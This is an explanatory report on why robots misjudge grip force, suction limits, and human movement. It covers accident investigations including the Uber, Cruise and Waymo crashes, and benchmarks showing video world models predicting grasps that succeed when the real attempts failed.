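The force that damages an object depends on where the fingers press. Park and colleagues have not yet checked their damage forces with a physical robot, but their eggshell model predicted the breaking loads in published tests of half eggshells with errors of 8–21%.

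A robot that aims for the middle of the egg's range can be wrong by a factor of about 3.4 in either direction without dropping or cracking the egg. For a heavy, fragile object, there may be no safe force at all. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 and an acceleration of 2 m/s², two fingers that press with no more than 3.2 newtons each can lift at most 0.27 kg. A paper cup with 300 ml of coffee weighs more than that, so unless the coffee stiffens the walls, every force is either too weak to hold the cup or strong enough to dent it. With a better estimate of the weight, the robot could tell that it needs a different grasp, such as one that supports the cup from below.

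### Tools that turn in the grip

The friction condition only prevents an object from sliding. A tool can satisfy it and still rotate, as a hammer does when two fingertips hold it by the end of the handle. The torque is $mgd$, where $d$ is the horizontal distance from the fingertips to the hammer's centre of mass. If each fingertip makes a round, flat contact of radius $R$ with even pressure, friction can resist a torque of at most

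$$\tau_{\max} = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\mu N R$$

If a robot grips a 0.6 kg hammer 20 cm from its centre of mass, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a contact radius of 1 cm, it needs about 7 newtons per finger to stop the hammer from sliding during a gentle lift, but 177 newtons per finger to stop it from turning. If the robot grips the hammer 2 cm from its centre of mass, about 18 newtons per finger is enough to stop it from turning.

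Where an object's weight lies can matter more than how much it weighs. In *Phys2Real*, GPT-5 placed a block's centre of mass 2 cm from its true position. With a 1 kg tool in the same fingers, an error of that size can mean that almost 30 newtons more grip force is needed.

Using the tool adds more torque. If a robot presses a scraper against a surface with a force of 10 newtons, and the scraper's tip is 20 cm from the robot's fingers, the contact can add as much as 2 newton metres, more than the hammer's weight did. A hammer blow adds far more for an instant. These forces depend on how strongly the paint sticks or how firmly the nail is lodged, which the camera doesn't show either.

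Even a light object of known weight can slip from a robot's grip. In *Labference* (2026), a GPT model chose the correct calibration weight for a laboratory task in all ten trials, but the robot completed only eight. In the failed trials, the weight slipped or fell from the robot's grasp. A picture of one failure shows the weight tilted between fingers that approached it at an angle.

### Suction on cardboard

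Many warehouse robots lift cartons with suction cups. A cup's greatest holding force is the pressure difference between the outside air and the inside of the cup, multiplied by the cup's area:

$$F = \Delta p \, A$$

Four suction cups, each 4 cm across, can hold about 300 newtons at a pressure difference of 60 kilopascals. Lifting an 8 kg carton with an upward acceleration of 2 m/s² takes 94 newtons, so the robot seems to have plenty in reserve. If the same carton is full of paper, lifting it takes about 340 newtons, which is more than the cups can hold, and the carton falls.

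Air also leaks into the cups through the porous cardboard, and under their lips where there is a crease, tape or dust. If the pump cannot keep up and the pressure difference falls to 20 kilopascals, the four cups hold about 100 newtons, barely enough for the 8 kg carton.

An uneven load makes a drop more likely. If the contents lie directly below one pair of cups, that pair must carry all 94 newtons, and it can hold about 150 with a good seal but only 50 with the leak. As the carton tilts, it peels one edge of a cup away from the board. Air rushes in, the cup loses its hold almost at once, and its share of the load passes to the others. Suction can fail with very little movement beforehand, whereas a finger grip often slides first.

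Suction cups on the side of a carton hold less weight than cups on top, because they carry it by friction. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the four cups could carry only about 150 newtons, even with a perfect seal. Depending on the wiring, an emergency stop can also cut power to a vacuum gripper, which then drops its load regardless of weight.

The trade outlet Healthcare Packaging describes a palletising robot whose suction head can lift 80 kg. The robot applies suction only in the middle for short cases and adds the outer zones for longer ones. After the robot moves a case to the pallet, a vacuum sensor checks that the case is still there. This prevents the robot from stacking a case it no longer holds, but the check comes too late to prevent the drop.

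### How people choose their grip

People guess from appearance too. In *Material perception and action* (Ingvarsdóttir, 2021), volunteers lifted matte or glossy paper cups of varying weight. Force sensors showed that their early grip force depended on the cup's look as well as its weight. Ingvarsdóttir attributes this to people using the surface to judge how hard the cup will be.

People then correct the guess quickly. In the 1980s the Swedish physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling had volunteers lift small objects between finger and thumb, and varied the weight or the surface, which was sandpaper, suede or silk. The volunteers squeezed only a little harder than necessary to prevent slipping. When the surface was more slippery than the last one, they began to adjust their grip within about a tenth of a second of touching it. When the object was unexpectedly light, they lifted it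 too fast, like the arm with the foam carton.

Two illusions show that this correction doesn't depend on perceiving the weight correctly. In the size-weight illusion, the larger of two equally heavy objects feels lighter. Similarly, in the material-weight illusion, a block that looks like metal feels lighter than an equally heavy block that looks like polystyrene. At first people apply too much force to the object that looks heavier. After a few lifts they use nearly the same force for both, although one still feels lighter.

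A robot can guess an object's weight or friction from its appearance, as long as it can use touch to correct the guess before the object slips or breaks. Many robot policies lack this correction step.

### What learned policies do when the weight changes

VLAs often don't choose a grip force at all. Park and colleagues tested ten publicly available VLAs in the SimplerEnv simulator. On the six more delicate objects, the models completed 48.3% of the tasks, but only 13.5% without damaging the object. For the egg and the boiled potato, nine of the ten models never succeeded without damage.

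The models closed the gripper almost fully on nearly everything. Their training data usually reduces the gripper's movements to "open" and "closed", so they have no examples of closing it partway. The gripper pushes harder the further it is from the position it has been told to reach. At the stiffness used in the tests, a command to close fully on an object 4 cm wide nominally produces 20 newtons per finger, about four times the force that cracks the egg. The results therefore depend on the gripper's settings as well as the model.

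Park and colleagues retrained one model with labels giving a suitable force for each kind of object, where possible halfway between the force that lifts it and the force that damages it. Damage-free success on the delicate objects rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but overall success fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. The boiled potato went from no damage-free successes to seven in twelve trials. The paper and plastic cups still had none, probably because the labels did not distinguish them from sturdier cups. The training also differed in other ways, so the new labels may not account for all the change.

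A gripper that always closes fully leaves a large margin against slipping. This may explain why extra weight did less harm than expected in Xu's simulated tests. Some of these tests used sealed containers, which looked the same whatever they weighed. A milk carton, for example, went from 31.7 g to 308.9 g, and the instruction changed from "the milk" to "the full carton of milk". The success rate of one policy, SmolVLA, fell from 71% to 12% over all the sealed containers. Most of this drop came from the new wording, since rewording the instruction without adding weight lowered the rate nearly as much. Each policy's success rate was at most 8 percentage points lower with full containers than when the instruction called the container empty.

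In Xu's tests where the containers' contents were visible, two policies lifted the heavier containers faster than the empty ones, whereas people lift heavy things more slowly.

Changes in appearance can make such tests harder to interpret in other ways. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) compares grippers in simulation and separates the effects of a new appearance from those of new physics.

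Changing only the gripper's look in the simulator reduced two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, to 0 and 2 successes in 100 attempts. With changed physics and the familiar look, the same policies succeeded 43 and 35 times. Two other policies did worse with the changed physics. The new gripper was also longer, which affected both versions of the test, but the results show why a fair test of weight has to keep everything visible the same.

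In *VTLA-RL*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) loaded a drinks can and a milk carton with hidden weights. They compared policies with a fixed gentle or firm grip against one that uses touch sensors to adjust its grip. The simulated can weighed 150, 200 or 250 g. In the tests on a real robot, the can weighed 150, 550 or 700 g and the carton 100, 500 or 650 g.

| Success rate | Lightest | Middle | Heaviest |
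|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated can, gentle grip | 98% | 48% | 32% |
| Simulated can, firm grip | 98% | 94% | 18% |
| Simulated can, adjusted by touch | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Real can and carton, without touch | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| Real can and carton, with touch | 100% | 95% | 70% |

The real-robot rows are better evidence about touch, because both policies had the same kind of practice in simulation, whereas the fixed-grip policies had learned only from demonstrations. Each real-robot figure comes from 20 trials, so small differences mean little, but the gap at the heaviest weight is large. Wu and colleagues put a film on the touch sensors to make them more slippery, because the objects rarely slipped without it. The test therefore shows what happens when a grip is close to failing, and drops would be less common with bare sensors.

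The firm grip did worse than the gentle one on the heaviest simulated can, which the friction formula alone would not predict. Practice in simulation also improved the touch policy while raising its average force on the can by less than 3%. Wu and colleagues suspect the policy learned to apply force in a way that suits the object's shape. In one recorded trial, the robot detected the object slipping, opened its gripper, changed its position and took hold again.

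The training method also matters for robotic hands with several fingers. In *PiHand* (2026), simulated hands had to handle objects with four times their normal mass. The policy's success rate fell by 12%, 53% or 67% relative to its normal level, depending on the training method. Each policy had only one training run, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

### Reported accidents

Almost all the detailed evidence of drops comes from laboratories and simulators, and companies mostly publish successes. For example, Generalist AI, which develops robot models, describes one of its robots catching a slipping washer and pushing it into a foam slot, but gives no figures for how often such a recovery fails.

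*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, which mostly resulted in amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23, which mostly resulted in fractures of the legs and feet. These totals don't show whether any of the robots had misjudged a load.

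The case titles in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include a worker crushed by a robot arm in 2024 and another whose head was crushed in a die in 2023. Being crushed by a machine differs from being hit by something it dropped. For example, a worker at an Australian fertiliser factory was killed by a palletiser, a robot that stacks goods. According to WorkSafe's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), he entered the fenced area while the robot still had power and accidentally triggered a light sensor. The arm moved and trapped him against steel rollers. A gap in the fence had let people in without setting off a safety device. The regulator's account does not cite the weight of the load as a factor.

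Published investigations that trace an accident to a misjudged weight or a failed grip are hard to find. That is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare. US employers have to report deaths, amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, but a robot that drops a carton on an empty floor causes none of these.

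## How do robots misjudge how a person will move?

A robot working near a person has to plan for where that person will be. The person can stop, turn or reach out at any moment, so a single good measurement can't settle the question as it can for the weight of a closed carton. The robot's software has to find the person (detection), work out how their body and limbs are arranged (pose), estimate how fast they are moving (velocity) and judge what they are about to do (intention).

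A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in the half second that a robot can easily need to capture an image, process it and stop a heavy arm. Hands move faster. Engineers who place safety sensors around machines commonly assume a hand speed of 2 m/s, or 40 cm in 0.2 seconds. If the robot processes five images a second, the hand can be at rest in one image and inside the gripper in the next.

### Detection, pose, velocity and intention

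The simplest way detection fails is that something, such as a rack or a parked van, blocks the robot's view. A robot can also detect a person but get the pose wrong. Some software reduces a person to a point on the floor plan. If a worker standing 1 m from the robot stretches an arm towards it, the point is still 1 m away, but the worker's fingers are only about 30 cm away.

Even with the right pose in every image, the velocity can be wrong, because the software calculates it from the difference between two positions:

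$$\hat{v} = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\Delta t}$$

Suppose a robot estimates a person's speed by comparing their positions in two images taken 0.1 seconds apart, and each position is typically off by 2 cm. The speed is typically off by 0.28 m/s, which adds 14 cm of error to a forecast for half a second ahead. Comparing positions half a second apart reduces the error in speed to about 0.06 m/s, but the estimate lags behind changes in the person's speed. If someone walking at 1.6 m/s stopped suddenly 0.1 seconds ago, their estimated speed is still 1.28 m/s, and the forecast puts them 0.64 m past where they stopped. The software must also match each person correctly across the two images. If two workers cross paths and the software swaps them, it can get both velocities wrong even though every position it measured was right.

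Finally, a robot can measure a person's velocity exactly and still mispredict where they will be. If a care-home resident stops mid-step, they can be up to 0.8 m short of the predicted position half a second later. If they turn sharply by 90 degrees instead, the prediction can be off by up to 1.1 m.

### Can models derive speed from video?

Range sensors and tracking programs can measure a person's velocity directly, but a VLM that plans a robot's actions from video may have to estimate it. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well VLMs estimate size, speed and acceleration, using 3,355 questions about 569 videos that are typically two to three seconds long. Some videos are computer simulations, some show experiments the researchers filmed with several cameras, and others come from the internet.

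Each question gives the model one true measurement and asks for another. This works because a video by itself shows distances only in pixels. One real measurement sets the scale, $\gamma$, in metres per pixel:

$$\gamma = \frac{S_{\text{world}}}{S_{\text{pixel}}}, \qquad v_{\text{world}} = \gamma \, v_{\text{pixel}}$$

Here $S$ is an object's size and $v$ its speed. Suppose a pool ball 5.7 cm wide takes up 40 pixels and crosses the image at 700 pixels per second. The scale is about 1.4 mm per pixel, so the ball is rolling at 1 m/s. If the objects also move towards or away from the camera, the question includes their distance from it.

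For each answer, Li and colleagues check whether the relative error is below 90%, 80% and so on down to 10%, and then below 5%. The score is the percentage of these ten limits that the answer meets. An answer that is 45% too high or too low meets five of them and scores 50.

They also asked 161 of the simpler questions again, first without the video, then with the video but with a false measurement. They made the false measurement by multiplying the true one by a factor between 0.001 and 700. A model that uses the measurement should multiply its answer by the same factor. For example, if the pool ball were 5.7 m wide, it would be rolling at 100 m/s.

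| | All questions | 161 questions, with video | Without video | False measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 46.0 | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.0 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| People | 55.6 | – | – | – |

The best model came close to the human average, but that is a low standard because the volunteers judged the videos by eye, while a program with access to every pixel could calculate many of the answers almost exactly. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s, a 45% error in the estimated speed puts the forecast of their position off by 0.36 m after half a second.

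Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly guess from remembered sizes and speeds and hardly use the video. The scores support a weaker claim. GPT-5.1 lost 17 points without the video and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 15, so both made some use of it. But they still scored 39 and 46 without it, Grok 4.1 lost only 3 points, and GPT-5 did much better without the video than with it.

The false measurements lowered GPT-5.1's score by almost three quarters, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by half and Qwen's by a third. (Li and colleagues write that most models' scores dropped by 80%, which is more than their table shows.) In one example from Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026), the researchers told a model that a car was 6,000 m long and asked for its width. No car is that long, so a model that ignores the stated length is not necessarily bad at measuring. The result still matters for robots, because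 true values can be unusual too. A model that answers with the usual walking speed will be wrong about a sprinting child, just as the VLM in Lin and colleagues' test was wrong about an empty can.

When the researchers asked the models for the pixel measurements first, then the scale, then the answer, only three of the 21 improved. GPT-5's score rose from 34.2 to 53.7, but GPT-5.1's fell from 56.1 to 27.7. Many models got the pixel measurements wrong and carried the error through each later step. Larger models did better. Qwen3-VL's overall score rose from 29.0 with 2 billion parameters to 46.0 with 32 billion.

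QuantiPhy is only indirect evidence about people near robots. Its cameras hardly move, while a mobile robot's camera moves all the time, and its objects are rigid, while a walking person swings their arms and legs. The models it tested also date from 2025. But the results are a good reason to give a robot's planner a measured speed from a tracker or range sensor instead of a VLM's estimate.

### Three ways to forecast a path

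The simplest forecast assumes that the person will keep going at the same speed in the same direction:

$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = x(t) + v(t)\,\tau$$

Here $x$ is the person's current position, $v$ is their velocity and $\tau$ is how far ahead in time the robot is predicting. This constant-velocity model needs no training and works well over short times, because people mostly keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. Its errors grow quickly with $\tau$. If someone walking at 1.6 m/s brakes at 3 m/s², the forecast is 0.38 m too far after half a second and almost 1.2 m too far after one second.

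A goal-based model starts from a list of places the person might be heading for. It updates the probability of each goal $g$ as the person moves:

$$P(g \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid g)\,P(g)$$

Suppose a robot predicts where a nurse will walk from past visits, in which the nurse went to the medicine cabinet 90% of the time and to the bed 10% of the time. This time the nurse is heading for the bed, and each new observation is twice as likely for someone going there as for someone going to the cabinet. The robot's estimate for the bed rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%, so the bed becomes the likelier goal only after the fourth observation. With an observation every 0.2 seconds, the nurse has walked about 1.3 m by then. If the nurse instead bends down to pick up a dropped pen, more observations won't correct the forecast, because the robot considers only the cabinet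 and the bed as possible goals.

Learned trajectory predictors are neural networks trained on recordings of people moving. They usually take a person's recent positions, often with a map and the positions of others nearby, and predict one or more future paths. They can learn patterns that nobody specified, such as how people slow down before a doorway. But training minimises average error, so rare movements have little effect on what a network learns. Suppose one recording in 10,000 contains a stumble, and a network that ignores stumbles is wrong by 0.8 m on that recording and by 0.1 m on the others. Ignoring stumbles raises its average error by less than a tenth of a millimetre, so training does almost nothing to correct it.

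A network that outputs a single path can predict one that nobody takes. If half the people in the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared error runs through the middle. Developers avoid this by having the network output several paths, each with a probability, but that helps only if the robot's planner also accounts for the less likely paths.

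Sudden turns, stumbles, hidden people and reactions to the robot cause trouble for all three methods, in different ways:

| | Constant velocity | Goal-based | Learned from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden turn or stop | Continues straight on until new positions change the velocity | Needs several observations, and the new goal has to be on the list | Works only if similar turns in the recordings had visible warning signs |
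| Stumble | Extrapolates a walk that has ended | No goal explains the movement | Has seen too few examples |
| Person hidden from view | Has no position to start from | Has no path to compare with the goals | Can learn where people tend to step out, but not when |
| Reaction to the robot | Has no term for the robot | Includes the robot at most as an obstacle | Learned how people reacted to other robots or to each other |

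Stumbles are especially hard to handle for software that treats a person as a point on the floor. When someone trips, their feet stop while their head and shoulders keep moving forward. A tracker that follows the feet registers the person as stopped when they are about to fall stretched out on the floor ahead.

People's reactions to a robot are hard to predict because the robot acts on its forecast, and its actions change what the person does. A robot in a corridor might forecast that a person will pass on its left, and move right to make room. If the person then steps to that side too, the robot's own movement has made a reasonable forecast out of date. Some predictors allow for a wider range of movements when a person behaves unexpectedly, which gives the robot a reason to slow down.

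### Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe

Self-driving cars provide the best-documented cases because government agencies investigate serious road accidents in far more detail than most robot accidents. Uber and Cruise have both stopped developing robotaxis, but logs from two cases involving their cars show how a forecast can fail from one fraction of a second to the next.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was travelling at about 71 km/h and first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 m away. The car tracked her until the crash but never classified her as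 a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
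| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's software predicted each object's movement from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, but it gave no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it had only one position and couldn't calculate a velocity.

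The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software predicted that she would either stand still or travel along the next lane. The problem began when the software misclassified her, although the car's sensors were locating her throughout. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have calculated that something was moving sideways towards the car's lane, whatever it was. The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their measured velocity to predict a crossing, but only if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians.

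A correct forecast 2.6 seconds before the impact would still have left the car room to stop. The software first classified her as a bicycle at that point, when the car was about 50 m away, and the car needed about 42 m to stop within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. The software didn't forecast a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car could no longer stop in time. It then delayed braking for another second, as Uber had programmed it to do because the company worried about false alarms. The car was still doing about 63 km/h when it hit her.

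According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat was distracted by her phone and not watching the road. Uber's weak safety procedures contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. But the new version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

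### Cruise's 2023 crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, just after another car had hit a woman in San Francisco, a driverless Cruise car hit her too and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combines the report's scattered timelines into one and is often more critical of the car than Exponent is.

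The woman stepped into the crosswalk against the signal as the Cruise car and a Nissan in the next lane accelerated towards it. The Cruise car's learned predictor correctly forecast that she would be out of the car's lane before the car arrived. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in the lane, the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

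She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise software's forecasts for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the software didn't check whether the two might collide, so it didn't account for where a collision might throw her.

The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. By then the Cruise software was tracking her only intermittently. She landed about 6.5 m in front of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and the software sent its first braking command about half a second later. The car hit her at 30 km/h.

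Exponent concludes that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman cites the same analysis to argue the opposite, that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. The car's stopping distance supports Koopman's view. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car at about 30 km/h stops in a little over 4 m, which leaves it about a quarter of a second to react. Exponent notes that a human driver would typically need more than a second.

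The car stopped briefly after the impact, and its next move depended on where the software had located her. Just before the impact, most of her body was too close to the car for its lidar, a laser range sensor, to detect. The lidar picked up only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side collision was to pull over. Although the car was already in the outermost lane, an error in its map kept the software from accepting that lane as a place to stop.

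According to Koopman, the car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise, Koopman writes, it might have continued for up to 30 m.

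Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of this second movement, because after a collision Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The software was wrong about where the woman was, and so about what the car was doing to her. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. Its recall notice, as quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a fault that could occur when a pedestrian was "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path.

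### A child behind a parked car

In a more recent crash, the car had no earlier movement to extrapolate from. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a 9-year-old crossing the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, as the local news site Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports. The car was doing about 27 km/h when the child appeared. It slowed sharply but still hit the child, who had minor injuries.

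A child who runs at 3 m/s and becomes visible 1 m from a car's path reaches that path in a third of a second. A car at 27 km/h travels 2.5 m in that time and needs about another 4 m to stop, even with hard braking. No method can forecast the path of a child it has not detected, so the car has to slow down beforehand wherever a child might be out of sight.

There were clues in the details NHTSA (2026) noted when it opened its own investigation. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Similarly, a warehouse robot passing the end of a rack can detect that the rack is hiding part of the aisle, even though it can't detect whether someone is about to step out.

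### Robot arms in Moscow and South Korea

Public accounts of accidents with robot arms are much less detailed. At a tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a chess-playing robot broke a 7-year-old boy's finger. According to Assembly's *How to Conduct a Robot Risk Assessment*, the robot was an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper and was playing three opponents at once. To capture a piece, it removed that piece from the board, then put its own on the empty square. McGourty, in *Chess robot breaks boy's finger*, explains that the boy made his reply between these two steps. He reached for the square just as the robot was about to put its piece there, and the gripper trapped his finger.

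The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022) reports that chess officials blamed the boy for not waiting. One official called it the first incident in the robot's 15 years of playing against people. But the robot's routine was safe only if every opponent waited, and neither account mentions a sensor that could have detected a hand. There had also been a warning in 2010, when the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik took a pause by the robot as a chance to offer his hand for a draw and had to pull it back quickly when the robot played on. Both players seem to have misread a pause in the robot's movement, and the robot could not adjust to their reactions.

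In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in South Korea crushed to death a worker from a robotics company who was checking whether it worked properly. Police said the robot had apparently identified the man as a box, according to a Yonhap report in The Korea Times (2023). That would be a recognition error, unlike the Cruise car's second movement, where the software's classification of the woman made no difference.

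A police official quoted anonymously in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) rejected this version. The robot was a simple machine that used sensors to detect boxes and moved them onto pallets. Security footage indicated that the man had approached it holding a box, which probably triggered it. Police were still investigating and were also considering a technical defect or human error. If the official was right, the sensor correctly detected a box, but the machine had no information about the man holding it.

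## Why do learned models predict successful grasps that did not happen?

A robot's software can test an action before the arm moves by having a world model predict the result, but the prediction can be wrong. In an example from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a real gripper reached for a piece of fruit and missed. Given the same starting image and arm movements, a world model produced a convincing video of the gripper picking the fruit up.

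### How a video world model learns

Developers train a video world model on recordings that pair camera images with the robot's movements. Many current models use a method called flow matching. The software compresses the recorded video into a block of numbers, $z_0$, and mixes it with random noise, $\epsilon$:

$$z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,z_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

Here $\sigma$ runs from 0 (the clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives this mixture along with the first image and the robot's movements, and learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - z_0$. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps, guided by the first image and the planned movements.

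Training usually averages the error over the whole picture. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the small area where gripper and object meet therefore contributes little to the average. If a fruit covers 1% of the picture, getting it completely wrong adds the same amount to the average squared error as an error one-tenth as large in every pixel.

Developers use these models to test a policy without a robot, to choose between possible actions, and to produce extra training videos. A falsely predicted success harms all three uses. For example, a planner comparing two grasps can pick the one that misses.

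### Mostly successes in the training data

Most robot datasets contain mostly successful expert demonstrations, and collectors often discard failures, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). In such data, an object almost always rises after a gripper closes around it. A model can therefore learn to predict the rise from the gripper closing, whether or not the fingers touched the object.

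Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple version of this. Suppose every starting situation $x$ appears in the data with only one action, $a = \pi(x)$. Then for any predictor $f(x, a)$ there is another that ignores the action:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

In the proof, a model that uses the robot's action and one that ignores it give the same answer on every recorded example, so they have the same training error. This shows only that the data allow a model to ignore the action. A real network might still learn what actions do by comparing similar situations.

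Tests suggest that some networks learn little about which actions lead to failure. Xu and colleagues changed the actions partway through successful demonstrations in the LIBERO simulator, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, and ran the changed actions to see which failed. They then tested Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value for how well the task will go. The average value was 0.601 for 484 failing sequences and 0.603 for their successful counterparts.

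A planner that accepted every action with a value above 0.5 would accept 79% of the failing sequences but only about 70% of the successful ones. If half of all candidate actions were going to succeed, only 47% of the accepted ones would succeed, slightly worse than choosing at random.

Models can also predict too little movement. Zhao and colleagues simulated grasps that were off-centre, turned or badly timed, so that the gripper often pushed or tilted the object or let it slip. They compared five pretrained models with a baseline that repeats the first image. The best model's error in the object's position was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. The models tended to predict that the object would stay near its starting place even when the gripper had pushed it away.

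### Predictions compared with real recordings

WorldOracle, published in October 2026, tests world models against 335 recordings of real robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model receives the starting image and the movements from a recording, and Duan and colleagues compare the video it generates with what happened. About 40% of the attempts recorded under human control failed.

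They tested seven models, five of them on robots. The overall score is the average of three scores out of 100: whether each attempt ends in the right physical state, whether the arm and objects are in the right places throughout, and whether the area around them looks right. These are the results for the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, under human control:

| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full recording (about 2 minutes) | Physical state, full recording |
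|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 42.1 |

All the models predicted the arm's position more accurately than the object's. In the first 30 seconds, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The arm is easier to predict because the input already specifies how it moves. To place the object correctly, the model has to predict whether the fingers made contact and whether the grip held.

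The scores fall over time because a model builds a long video in pieces, and each piece continues from images the model has already predicted. If the model wrongly shows the fruit in the gripper after 10 seconds, the next piece starts from that error. GE-Sim 2.0's score fell least on the AgiBot. Its input includes maps that mark the gripper's pose at the right place in the image, which may help, but its developers had also pretrained it on a similar robot. On a different robot, YAM, its score fell from 65.8 to 51.2, a slightly larger drop than IRASim's (52.1 to 40.8).

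A lack of failures in the training data can't be the whole explanation. Before the AgiBot test, Duan and colleagues trained the models further on recordings in which about 20% of attempts were failed or clumsy, but the models still made large errors about objects. The scores combine successful and failed attempts, though, so they don't show how much of the error was bias towards success.

### Did the gripper touch the object first?

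Often there is no real recording to compare with, because no robot has carried out the action. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, instead check whether a video is physically plausible. One of their tests, from November 2026, rests on the rule that an object should start to move only after the robot touches it. It works as follows:

1. Software outlines the object, tracks its edge and marks the frames in which it moves.
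2. It outlines the gripper and selects up to 12 frames in which the gripper and the object are closest.
3. A VLM looks at a close-up of each selected frame and the two frames before it. It estimates the probability that the gripper is touching the object ($P_C$) and the probability that this is unclear ($P_U$).
4. The frame scores $100\,(P_C + \tfrac{1}{2}P_U)$. Only frames followed by movement within the next 36 frames count, and the best of them gives the video's score.

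The third step is needed because a gripper in front of an object can overlap it in the image without touching it. The final result also includes a second VLM's judgement of 16 frames from across the video.

Given one video with a contact error and one without, the method ranked them correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 80.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which used only 16 frames. But the method also raised a false alarm on 17.7% of real recordings, while Gemini did so on 8.5%.

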